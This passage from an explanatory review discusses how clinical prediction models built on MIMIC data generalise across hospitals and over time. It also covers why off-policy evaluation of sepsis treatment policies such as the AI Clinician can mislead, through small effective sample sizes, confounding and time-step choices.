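Pooling usually matched the best model trained on any single outside dataset, and it did not require knowing in advance which dataset that would be. It failed for kidney injury in Switzerland, and the pooled models often overestimated risk. Five training methods designed to find relationships that hold across hospitals did not help consistently. One raised the Swiss kidney-injury score from 0.683 to 0.754 but did markedly worse than ordinary training when tested on the other three datasets.

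The study also shows that a stable score can wrongly suggest that a model has transferred without loss. A sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 there and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV itself reached 0.824. Sepsis is easier to predict in MIMIC-IV, and the eICU model fell short of the performance possible there. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend that teams also train a model on the new dataset alone and report its score for comparison.

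In the newest of these studies, Bohlen and colleagues used 28 inputs, mostly vital signs and blood results, and deliberately left out drugs, treatments and reasons for admission, which depend on local practice. Even so, the AUROC of models that predicted death fell by 0.06 to 0.115 when they were moved between Boston and Dresden. The best models had local AUROCs of almost 0.90.

Predictions of whether a patient would stay a week or longer transferred less well. Boosted decision trees trained in Boston scored 0.78 there and 0.58 in Dresden, where the best locally trained model scored 0.74. Length of stay depends on when a hospital chooses to discharge people, which a model cannot learn from another hospital's data. Models trained in Dresden and tested in Boston lost much less, between 0.01 and 0.09, partly because the Boston stays are easier to rank. Comparison with a local model is therefore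 more informative than the drop in score.

Simple models lost less performance when moved to another hospital. For predicting death, logistic regression's score fell by about 0.06 in both directions, and a neural network's fell by 0.10 or more. The best score after a move came from a model of intermediate flexibility, which fits a separate curve for each input and adds the curves together. Bohlen and colleagues checked whether the complex models had relied more on misleading inputs such as albumin and found that all the models had learned similar trends. They suggest that the complex models also pick up subtle local patterns that plots of single inputs don't show.

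Sometimes a model ranks patients almost as well in a new hospital, but its probabilities become less accurate. *FIRST-ICU*, a 2026 study, describes a model trained on MIMIC-IV that forecasts the need for ventilation and for drugs that support the circulation. In Amsterdam its AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.03 lower, and never below 0.93. But it systematically overestimated the probability of treatment, and the mean squared error of its probabilities for blood-pressure drugs rose from 0.058 to 0.090. The AUROCs are probably high partly because a patient who is on a ventilator now will usually still be on it an hour later.

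### The MIMIC-III benchmark at Stanford

Several dozen teams have compared their mortality models on a public benchmark that Harutyunyan and colleagues built from MIMIC-III. The models predict death in the hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) reran the benchmark's model and then tested it on 6,407 stays at Stanford.

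| | MIMIC-III model in Boston | MIMIC-III model at Stanford | Model retrained at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.499 | 0.408 | 0.500 |
| Share of deaths flagged | 26% | 19% | 18% |

The loss of 0.034 in AUROC is almost exactly the typical loss in the later meta-analysis, but the other measures look worse. At Stanford the model missed four out of five deaths and predicted an average risk of 7.0%, while 10.2% of patients died. It also underestimated the risk in Boston, but by less (10.4% predicted against 11.6% actual). Part of the difference may come from the records. Boston staff charted blood pressure in about 43 of the 48 hours and Stanford staff in about 20, and Stanford had no data on capillary refill, one of the model's 17 inputs. Retraining on local data restored the model's ranking of patients by risk but left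 the share of deaths flagged as low as before, so differences between the hospitals can't fully explain the missed deaths.

Röösli and colleagues also broke the results down by ethnicity and type of insurance. In Boston the model ranked Black patients less accurately than white patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, less accurately than those with private insurance. Death rates don't explain either gap, because they were similar in the groups being compared. At Stanford the Medicaid gap disappeared, while the gap for Black patients remained. After retraining at Stanford, the model again made worse predictions for Medicaid patients, and its predictions for Black patients were much worse than for any other group.

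The results for Black patients at Stanford rest on only about 33 deaths (9.3% of 354 stays). By the rule of thumb for an AUROC of 0.80, that gives a margin of about 0.09 on either side, and the retrained model's test set contained only a fraction of those stays. The evidence that a disparity exists in both Boston and Stanford is stronger than the evidence for its size in either. The results also suggest that collecting data from a second hospital does not by itself remove a disparity, since the model built on Stanford's own patients had the largest one.

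### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Some models do transfer well. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina used its records from 2014 and 2015 to build Sepsis Watch, a neural network that estimates the risk of sepsis every hour. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Two of the departments belong to hospitals and two stand alone. They published the study as *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, and their preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the results by site.

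| Emergency department | AUROC | Area under the precision–recall curve | Share of sepsis cases caught when one alert in five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City Hospital | 0.919 | 0.252 | 76% |
| Barberton Hospital | 0.906 | 0.248 | 71% |
| Green (stand-alone) | 0.960 | 0.177 | 27% |
| Wadsworth (stand-alone) | 0.928 | 0.216 | 61% |

All four AUROCs are higher than the model's original internal result at Duke, which the preprint gives as 0.88 in one passage and 0.83 in another. Only Green's exceeds the model's 0.94 on later Duke patients.

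Several things made this an easier move than the one from Boston to Berlin, where a sepsis model fell to 0.67. Duke and Summa used the same rule for sepsis: at least two signs of inflammation, an order for a blood culture, and a sign of organ damage. The Berlin team had to use a different one. The Duke rule also relies on temperature, heart rate, white-cell count and other measurements that the model takes as inputs, so in any hospital those inputs show when a patient is one abnormal reading short of the definition. Finally, emergency departments treat everyone from people with sprained ankles to people in septic shock, and only 3.4% of these visits involved sepsis. Ranking such a varied group is easier than ranking patients who are all sick enough for intensive care.

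Sepsis Watch had its highest AUROC at Green, but its alerts would have worked worst there. At a threshold where one alert in five is correct, it would have caught about a quarter of Green's sepsis cases. A hospital that chose the site for a first trial by AUROC alone would have chosen the wrong one.

The alert workload at Akron City is also uncertain. The preprint reports 7 alerts a day at that threshold, but 29 a day in another passage at nearly the same setting. The department had about 166 visits a day. If 3.4% involved sepsis and the model caught 76% of those, there would be about four correct alerts a day, and so about 21 alerts in all, which is closer to 29 than to 7. Duke's own team led the study. Valan and colleagues recommend a silent trial before choosing a threshold. The study is good evidence that a hospital's model can work at other hospitals, but it used no MIMIC data and provides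 little evidence about models developed on MIMIC-IV.

### Why sorting by date does not test the future

To check whether a model stays accurate over time, a team would train it on earlier patients and test it on later ones. Sorting MIMIC-IV admissions by date doesn't make this possible, because the dataset shifts each patient's dates by a different random offset. For example, a patient admitted in 2009 with an offset of 180 years appears in 2189, while a patient admitted in 2021 with an offset of 100 years appears in 2121. A team that trains on the earliest 80% of admissions and tests on the rest would put the 2021 patient in the training set and the 2009 patient in the test set.

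Across hundreds of thousands of patients, splitting MIMIC-IV by sorted dates is close to random with respect to the real calendar. It preserves the true order only of each patient's own admissions. Unless the team also keeps each patient's stays on one side of the split, it will train on many patients' first stays and test on their later ones. A "temporal validation" based on these dates is therefore an ordinary internal validation, possibly with some patients in both the training and test sets.

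The three-year windows allow an approximate test of performance in later years. If a patient's reference year falls in the 2011–2013 window, an admission dated three years after that reference year took place between 2014 and 2016. A team can train a model on admissions from one window and test it on admissions from the next. It can also assign each admission to the middle year of its range, which is wrong by at most one year. It cannot date a change in practice to a particular month, or compare the weeks before and after the hospital introduced a new protocol.

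### What happened to models over a decade

*AI Gone Astray* (2022) is the technical supplement to an investigation by the health news site STAT and researchers at MIT. The team used MIMIC-IV to train sepsis models that imitate the approaches of two companies, Epic and Dascena, and tracked the models' performance over the years. Some deteriorated, the worst being a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in sequence, built on the inputs that Epic uses. Its AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, barely better than guessing.

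The team traced the decline to technical drift, a change in how the hospital records data, and clinical drift, a change in the patients or their care. The models were reconstructions, so the figures don't show how the commercial products' performance changed over time. Epic's own figure for its model at the time was 0.76 to 0.83, according to Halamka and Cerrato (2022), in *lessons learned from misaligned algorithms*. Only some of the models deteriorated, which suggests that the choice of inputs and design matters as much as the passage of time.

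The largest known technical change in the period came in 2015, when the hospital switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). This increased the number of available diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. To measure the effect, Fernández-Narro's study used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019, trained a separate mortality model for each year, and tested each of the 12 models on every year. It first grouped the codes of both systems into broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, to make the switch less abrupt.

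Models still did best on years from the same side of the switch as their training data, and the data fell into two clusters, roughly 2008–2013 and 2015–2019. Some chapters shrank because the new system files their contents elsewhere, which shifted P(x) in the formula above. The link between certain codes and death also changed, which shifted P(y | x). The death rate, P(y), stayed stable.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about models in use. Its inputs were age, gender, ethnic group and the diagnosis and procedure codes from the same admission, and those codes leak the outcome. A change of codes would hardly affect a model based on vital signs. The dates are also uncertain by a year. Fernández-Narro acknowledges that this may have sharpened the break, but repeating the analysis with the original three-year groups led to the same conclusions. The study is most useful as a warning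 against training on codes from the whole of MIMIC-IV without checking which coding system they come from.

An abrupt break like this is visible, and a team can repair it by translating the codes. Gradual change in patients and treatment is harder to detect and needs fresh data, but it isn't always severe. In *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (2020), Duke's team tested Sepsis Watch on 39,786 visits from 2018, more than two years after the model's training data ended. The AUROC was 0.94, higher than in the original test. The rise probably reflects a different mix of patients, but it rules out a dramatic decline over those years.

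MIMIC-IV ends in 2022, so it does not reflect any later changes to the hospital's record software or laboratory methods. A model that performed consistently from 2008 to 2022 could still fail after such a change.

### Is a second public dataset enough?

Many teams treat a good result on a second public dataset as sufficient evidence of generalisability. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*, a 2026 study of patients in septic shock, developed its model on MIMIC-IV and tested it on eICU. It lists this test among its strengths, as improving "the credibility of model transportability". *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke*, from 2025, goes further by citing results from other models. Its own model came from MIMIC-IV alone, and it responds to the concern about relying on a single hospital by pointing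 to other MIMIC models that did well on eICU or on local data.

The eICU data come from 208 hospitals, so a model that fails on them almost certainly has a problem, and the test takes only time. The typical loss of 0.037 also means most MIMIC models keep much of their ranking ability elsewhere. But the success of one team's lactate model is weak evidence about another team's stroke model. A test on eICU also leaves out hospitals outside the US, recent patients, and anything particular to the hospital that will use the model.

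A model trained on records from many hospitals to predict whether a child would need intensive care in the coming hours performed excellently on a separate multi-hospital dataset. It did much worse when researchers tested it at one hospital in *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* (2024). When they rebuilt it from scratch on that hospital's data, with the same inputs and method, it again performed excellently. They attribute the failure largely to the outcome being predicted, because whether a child goes to intensive care depends on free beds, nursing capacity and local rules, which differ between hospitals. The second multi-hospital dataset averaged over those differences, so testing on it did not reveal them.

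Some tests described as external use data from the same hospital as the training data. *Predicting sepsis prognosis using deep learning with routine biomarkers* (2026) describes a model trained on MIMIC-III. It calls a test on 650 patients from MIMIC-IV "external validation", meant to assess the model "across institutions", although both databases come from the same Boston hospital. The only patients in the study from a different institution were 73 from the research team's own hospital, and the paper labels the test on them internal.

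A stronger design tests the model at hospitals whose records are not public, because other teams have not been able to tune their methods on those patients. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) developed a severity index on MIMIC-IV and tested it on patients from Emory Healthcare up to 2022 and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center up to 2023. Both are large American academic systems, however, so the result would be weak evidence of how the index would perform in a small Polish hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues similarly argue that a model meant for Germany needs testing in a range of German hospitals, and that success there would not show that it works in places with fewer resources.

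### Testing and recalibrating at each site

On this view, how well a model generalises always depends on where it is used, so each hospital should test a model on its own patients before relying on it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the same commercial product at four US health systems, and also recommends local validation.

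If the ranking holds but the probabilities are off, a hospital can recalibrate the model instead of replacing it. The usual method fits two numbers, a and b, to local outcomes:

log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds)

The first number raises or lowers every risk, and the second stretches or compresses the differences between patients. Recalibration could correct much of the overestimation in Amsterdam and the underestimation at Stanford. It can't improve the AUROC, because the order of the patients stays the same as long as b is positive. It also can't correct a reversed relation, such as the one between albumin and death in Dresden, so the model would have to be retrained.

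Results from Bohlen and colleagues suggest that retraining needs little local data. They trained models on growing samples of Dresden patients, with and without 55,832 Boston records from MIMIC-IV. For predicting death, the models trained on Dresden patients alone did better once there were more than about 500 local stays for logistic regression, 1,250 for a generalized additive model, and 4,250 for boosted trees.

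These thresholds don't show that 500 stays are enough for a good model. About 5.7% of the Dresden patients died, so 500 stays contain about 28 deaths. With 28 inputs, that is about one death per input, far below the roughly eight that the sample-size formula required for the blood-clot model. Bohlen and colleagues also simply mixed the two datasets, so at 500 local stays the Boston patients outnumbered the local ones by more than a hundred to one. Giving the local patients more weight, or training the model on the Boston data and then adjusting it on the Dresden data, might have kept the Boston data useful at larger numbers of local stays.

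Three Dutch hospitals use Pacmed Critical, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of having to return to intensive care, and each runs a version built on its own records. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025) describes building separate versions as slow, expensive and difficult for hospitals with few patients, and examines a single model for several hospitals as an alternative. Small hospitals also can't precisely check a model built elsewhere. A unit with 30 deaths a year would measure an AUROC of 0.80 to within about 0.10 on either side, which is more than twice the typical drop it would be trying to detect.

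## Testing treatment advice that was never followed

A hospital can check a risk prediction against its past patients because their records show who died. Treatment advice is harder to check. If a model recommends a low dose of norepinephrine for a patient whose doctor gave two litres of fluid instead, the record shows what happened after the fluid but not what would have happened after the drug. Every dataset of past care has this gap, however many patients or hospitals it covers.

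Researchers who test treatment advice on past records have to estimate outcomes under treatment that many of the patients never received. This is called off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment, or a set of probabilities over treatments, to each condition a patient can be in. Researchers use records of patients treated under the clinicians' policy to estimate the results of a different policy.

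### The AI Clinician

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make a sequence of choices from rewards. A game-playing program can learn by trying moves, but researchers cannot let a program experiment on intensive-care patients, so they train it on records of past decisions.

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in the 2018 paper *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Doctors disagree about the right balance between the two, so practice varies widely.

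Komorowski and colleagues cut each patient's record in MIMIC-III into four-hour steps. They sorted the measurements at each step into one of 750 patient states, and the treatment into one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. They then counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days, and the value of a treatment could range from −100 to +100. An algorithm searched for the treatment with the highest expected reward in each state, taking later treatments into account.

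The resulting policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the clinicians had given. Komorowski and colleagues estimated that its value was reliably higher than the clinicians'. In a second, much larger set of records from other US hospitals, deaths were least common among patients whose doses happened to match the advice. Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, gave the total number of patients as 96,000.

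### Reweighting the patients who matched

The AI Clinician's estimate came from importance sampling, which uses the patients whose treatment happened to agree with the new policy and gives more weight to those whose treatment was unusual. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic form:

estimated value = (1 / N) × Σ (wₙ × Rₙ)

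N is the number of patients, Rₙ is the reward for patient n, and wₙ is that patient's weight. For each step of the stay, researchers divide the probability that the new policy would give the treatment the patient received by the probability that clinicians would give it. They multiply these ratios together to get the weight.

Suppose a policy always recommends one treatment in each state, and a patient's treatment matched the recommendation at both of two steps. If clinicians give the recommended treatment half the time in the first state and a quarter of the time in the second, the patient's weight is (1 / 0.5) × (1 / 0.25) = 8, so this patient counts as eight. A patient who received a different treatment at either step has a weight of zero.

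The estimate is right on average only if the record contains every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Otherwise, patients whose treatment matched the policy's will differ from the rest in ways that weighting cannot correct. Clinicians must also have given the recommended treatment to some patients in every state where the policy recommends it. In practice, many patients must have received it, which is very hard to achieve over long stays.

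### Effective sample size

Take 20,000 patients, each with 18 four-hour steps, which is three days of care. The policy recommends one treatment per step.

| Steps at which clinicians match the advice | Chance of matching at all 18 | Patients who match throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 39.7% | 7,944 |
| 90% | 15.0% | 3,002 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 360 |
| 50% | 0.0004% | 0.08 |

At 80% agreement, all the evidence about the policy comes from 360 patients. At 50%, the expected number of patients is less than one, so the dataset provides no evidence about the full course of treatment.

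The count of matching patients can still overstate the evidence, because a few patients may carry most of the weight. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. The usual formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Suppose clinicians match the advice at 90% of steps for half of the 20,000 patients and at 70% for the other half. About 1,517 patients match throughout, four times as many as in the 80% row. But 1,501 of them come from the first half, with a weight of 6.7 each, and only 16 come from the second half, with a weight of 614 each. The effective sample size is 64, and the outcomes of those 16 patients determine half of the estimate.

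Gottesman and colleagues counted how many patients received the treatment a learned policy recommended, using 19,275 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III and much the same set-up as the AI Clinician. Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, an average of only 25 received the recommended treatment throughout. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167. The 25 patients were also unusual, staying for an average of 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, while the typical patient stayed for 13 steps. If 21% of 25 patients die, the 95% margin is about 16 percentage points either way, so the estimate is too imprecise to separate an excellent policy from a dangerous one.

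The effective sample size can be small even when each patient has few treatment decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs that prevent clots in 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea, with only two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the cohort, or about 94 patients. Doctors strongly favoured some treatments, giving the most common one to 59% of patients and the rarest to 1.7%.

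Other estimators reduce the problem without removing it. Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This introduces some bias but keeps the estimate within the possible range. Gottesman and colleagues' unweighted estimates fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying weights. It trains a model to predict the future reward of each treatment in each state, then averages the predictions for the treatments the policy recommends. Where clinicians rarely gave a treatment, the prediction is an extrapolation. Doubly robust methods combine these predictions with importance weights, so they also depend on the effective sample size, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out.

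Gottesman and colleagues recommend examining the weights before trusting any estimate and testing policies that stay close to clinicians' practice. They also suggest policies that offer several treatments with different probabilities, because this gives more patients a weight above zero. A doctor would see a few options, each with a level of confidence, and choose among them.

### Reasons that nobody recorded

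Adding patients would fix a small effective sample size but not confounding, in which something that influenced the treatment also influenced the outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical recorded measurements, so an algorithm assigns them to the same state. Half of them look ill, with cold, mottled skin, but nobody records it. The doctors give a vasopressor to most of the patients who look ill and to few of the others. The drug lowers mortality from 50% to 40% among those who look ill and from 10% to 8% among the rest.

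| | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look ill | 400 | 160 | 100 | 50 |
| Look well | 100 | 8 | 400 | 40 |
| All, as the record shows them | 500 | 168 (34%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

If every patient had received the drug, 24% would have died, compared with 30% if none had. Yet in the recorded data, the drug appears to nearly double the risk of death. A learning algorithm trained on these data would recommend against the drug, and off-policy evaluation would wrongly support that recommendation because it uses the same data.

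Gottesman and colleagues say that no statistic can establish that a dataset contains every confounder, so clinicians have to judge whether anything important is missing. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) develops estimates meant to withstand some unrecorded confounding. It uses sepsis treatment in MIMIC-III as a test case because the doctors probably relied on information outside the database.

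An algorithm can also discard a confounder that the database does contain. The AI Clinician reduced each patient to one of 750 states, so two patients in the same state may differ in ways that their doctors noticed and the database records. To test the effect of this grouping, Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states and learned a policy, then repeated this with different random starting points for the grouping. The new policies gave the same advice as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. At most one of these policies can be the best, and they differ because of a choice that has no clinical meaning.

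### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's five authors, released their analysis six months before the AI Clinician appeared in print. It describes several ways that testing a policy on past data can mislead. In their tests, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors seemed to do better than every other policy, including the clinicians'. The estimator keeps only patients whose treatment matched the policy, and patients who never needed either treatment were the least ill. A policy learned by a standard algorithm tended to advise minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm gave a higher value to minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried.

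They also examined the kind of evidence clinicians find most persuasive, a plot of mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended. For the learned policy, the plot is U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap is zero. But a random policy and a policy of no treatment produced nearly the same curves. Doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, so patients who received far more than a low recommended dose are likely to be very ill. The AI Clinician's finding that mortality was lowest where doses matched is open to this objection.

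In February 2019 Russell Jeter and three colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They too found that a zero-drug policy usually scored higher than the clinicians. They argued that the four-hour steps were too coarse and that the system might give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

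They replied that the zero-drug policy's result is meaningless because the estimator scores that policy using only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. This answers the crude version of the objection, but a milder bias is still possible. Patients who match any fixed policy for a whole stay are likely to have short and uncomplicated stays, as the 25 in Gottesman and colleagues' test set did.

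The reply also defended the policy against the criticism that it recommended rare treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. A 5% rate may be enough to estimate the effect of one decision, but at that rate only one patient in 8,000 would match the policy at three steps in a row.

Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy as evidence that their model of patients was accurate. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This is a good check of the arithmetic, but it tests the model only on the treatments clinicians chose, not on the alternatives in dispute.

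Komorowski and colleagues' strongest points were about Jeter's replication, which used a different model and only 5,366 patients. All of them had received both fluids and vasopressors, so the replication left out patients who were never started on one or the other, although deciding whether to start a drug is among the hardest parts of treating sepsis. Jeter had also shown a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for more than ten hours while doctors barely changed the dose. Komorowski and colleagues answered that external factors probably explained this. They may well be right, but then the data did not record the doctors' reasons, and the same must be true of other patients among the tens of thousands in their own study.

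Komorowski and colleagues conceded that their four-hour time steps were "quite coarse". They also conceded that their plot of dose gaps averaged each patient's gaps, so someone who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as having matched the advice exactly. They called the work a proof of concept that needed prospective trials and was nowhere near ready for use. Both sides agreed on that, but they disagreed about how much a retrospective estimate should count until the trials were done.

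### Cause and effect in four-hour windows

The four-hour step became a convention in sepsis research, but it can put events in the wrong order. Suppose a patient's blood pressure averages 75 between 04:00 and 08:00. At 08:30 it drops to 52, at 09:00 a nurse starts norepinephrine, and by 11:00 the pressure is 74. The two readings in the 08:00–12:00 window average 63.

| How the team pairs the data | Patient's state | Treatment | What the data seem to show |
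|---|---|---|---|
| Same window | 63 | Norepinephrine | Doctors gave the drug at a pressure of 63 |
| Treatment from the next window | 75 | Norepinephrine | The drug was given at 75, and the pressure then fell to 63 |

In the first pairing, the state can include the drug's own effect. This is a form of label leakage, because the model would have to give its advice at 08:00, before the readings for the next four hours exist. *Off by a beat*, a 2025 workshop paper, is about temporal misalignment in reinforcement learning for healthcare. The remedy is to shift the data by one step, so that each treatment is paired with the measurements from the previous window.

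Like other leakage, the error doesn't show up in tests on held-out patients, because a team processes its test set with the same code as its training set.

The one-step remedy can reverse the apparent order of events. In the second row of the table, the drop in pressure that prompted the drug now appears to follow it. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured this in MIMIC-IV patients receiving insulin by continuous infusion. They examined cases where a nurse measured blood glucose and staff then changed the insulin rate. When both events fell in the same window, grouping the data reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time, and wider windows made the problem worse. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

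Frost and colleagues tested whether such distortions matter in use with a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They trained a program to treat 30 virtual patients as a competent clinician would, with irregular times between decisions, and recorded its treatment. They then trained offline reinforcement learning models on the original records and on versions grouped into regular intervals, and let each model treat the virtual patients. Models trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician and up to 60% worse than models trained on the original records. Fitted Q-evaluation on the grouped data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved in the simulator.

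This is among the most direct evidence that a harmful policy can pass a retrospective test, since the simulator provides the outcomes that real records lack. The size of the effect may not carry over to sepsis, because the virtual patients are simpler than real ones and the simulated decisions came at random times, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse.

Shorter steps are an alternative. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours and found the best and most stable results at one and two hours. But the comparison relied on off-policy evaluation, and shorter steps make matching harder. With one-hour steps, three days of care contain 72 decisions, and clinicians would have to match the advice at 94.6% of them to leave the same 360 patients as before. They might match at that rate,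 because treatment often stays the same from one hour to the next.

The length of the time step is one of several choices that can change the result. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that changing the inputs, time step, reward or random seed of a sepsis model could each significantly change its advice. *Position* (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on public sepsis data and found that random policies sometimes beat the learned ones, depending on the reward and the evaluation method.

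### Copying the withdrawal of treatment

When doctors and a family decide to let a patient die in comfort, staff reduce the vasopressors while the patient's measurements get worse. A model that imitates clinicians can learn from these cases that a worsening patient needs less support. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested for this by changing one measurement at a time.

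Researchers trained two models on data from sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. The first predicts the next dose from the patient's measurements and previous doses. The second does not use previous doses and gives less weight to common patterns of treatment. The first looked better on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in predicting the clinicians' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for the second, and its value in fitted Q-evaluation was slightly higher (65.3 against 63.4).

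Ren and Liao then raised the lactate in the test patients' records and changed nothing else. High lactate signals that tissues are short of oxygen, and guidelines call for more resuscitation in response. The second model increased treatment by about 10%. The first reduced it by about 15%, though the reduction shrank at extreme lactate values. On MIMIC-IV, without retraining, the first model recommended lower vasopressor doses for low blood pressure with a fast heart rate and high lactate than for low blood pressure alone.

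The test shows that the first model's response contradicts the guidelines, but it doesn't explain why. Ren and Liao attribute the response to end-of-life care, though they had no labels for which patients had moved to such care and did not retrain the model without those patients. Changing lactate alone also creates combinations of values that few real patients have. Still, their method needs no outcome data and can reveal faults that both standard measures missed. Using MIMIC-IV as the second dataset adds little independent evidence because its patients come from the same hospital as those in the first.

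### Treatments with almost no record

ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark built from MIMIC-III, lets researchers compare treatment policies on simulated patients without handling the records. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, which make 17,825 combinations. Only 2,238 of these, about one in eight, appeared more than 20 times in the data, and the benchmark estimates what happens next only for those. For the rest, it assumes by default that a rare treatment is equal to the average of the common ones in the same state. An alternative setting assumes that the rare treatment kills the patient.

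Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, showed that this choice strongly affects estimated survival. A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78% under the first assumption, the same as the clinicians, and 1% under the second. The clinicians' survival rate falls from 78% to 42% because nearly half of simulated patients under their policy receive at least one rare treatment.

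Neither assumption is realistic, but together they give a range. Death is the worst outcome, so the second assumption always gives a lower limit on a policy's value. The first gives an upper limit if rare treatments have no hidden benefit. One policy is certain to be better than another when its lower limit is above the other's upper limit.

Alif and colleagues applied this rule to policies from 20 learning methods. Among comparisons where at least one policy used rare treatments, 46.3% had a clear winner, assuming that rare treatments had no hidden benefit. Without that assumption, only 6.6% did, because the upper limit then has to allow for rare treatments being excellent. Also without the assumption, none of a separate set of 19 policies was certain to beat the clinicians, or even the random policy.

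Their limits hold for the benchmark as released, but the benchmark's own estimates contain errors. When they repeated the exercise on simulators with known answers, no claim was wrong for the simulated sepsis patients as long as the common treatments' effects were exact. When those effects were estimated from a sample of records, about one claim in ten was wrong. A policy that uses only well-recorded treatments has a single value instead of a range, which is a strong practical reason for the restriction Gottesman and colleagues recommended.

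### How an apparent gain can disappear

Rhee's stroke study found a promising result that later disappeared. It used patients from a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals and based the reward mainly on disability three months after the stroke. In the first estimate by fitted Q-evaluation, the learned policy outperformed the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the estimated gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

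A common check on such a result is the E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the result away. The second result had an E-value of 18, which would normally count as very robust, but the problem was stroke severity, which the registry did record. Disability at three months mostly reflects how severe the stroke was on arrival, and a model using only information from before treatment explained 70% of its variation. Doctors also treat severe strokes differently. The reward therefore partly reflected which patients were already likely to do badly, and the estimate attributed part of that difference to the treatment.

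Rhee subtracted each patient's expected disability from their actual disability, so that the reward measured whether patients did better or worse than expected, and made the same correction to the penalty. The gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). With disability after one year as the outcome, it fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. The correction can also remove some real benefit, but Rhee puts that at no more than about 27%, too little to explain a fall of three quarters. The original gain was tiny anyway, equivalent to about 0.06 of a point on a disability scale from 0 to 6 if converted into disability alone.

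The registry is not an intensive-care dataset, and the size of the bias could be quite different for sepsis. But the AI Clinician's outcome, death within 90 days, also depends heavily on how ill the patient was at the start, so it is reasonable to ask for the same check on the AI Clinician.

Some recent results look better. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate clinicians' doses and a separate model to estimate the value of each dose. The language model proposes several treatments that clinicians might plausibly give, and the second model picks one. On held-out MIMIC-III patients, a doubly robust method estimated the value of this combined policy to be 0.214 higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), and fitted Q-evaluation gave a consistent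 result. These values are in units of reward, not percentage points of mortality.

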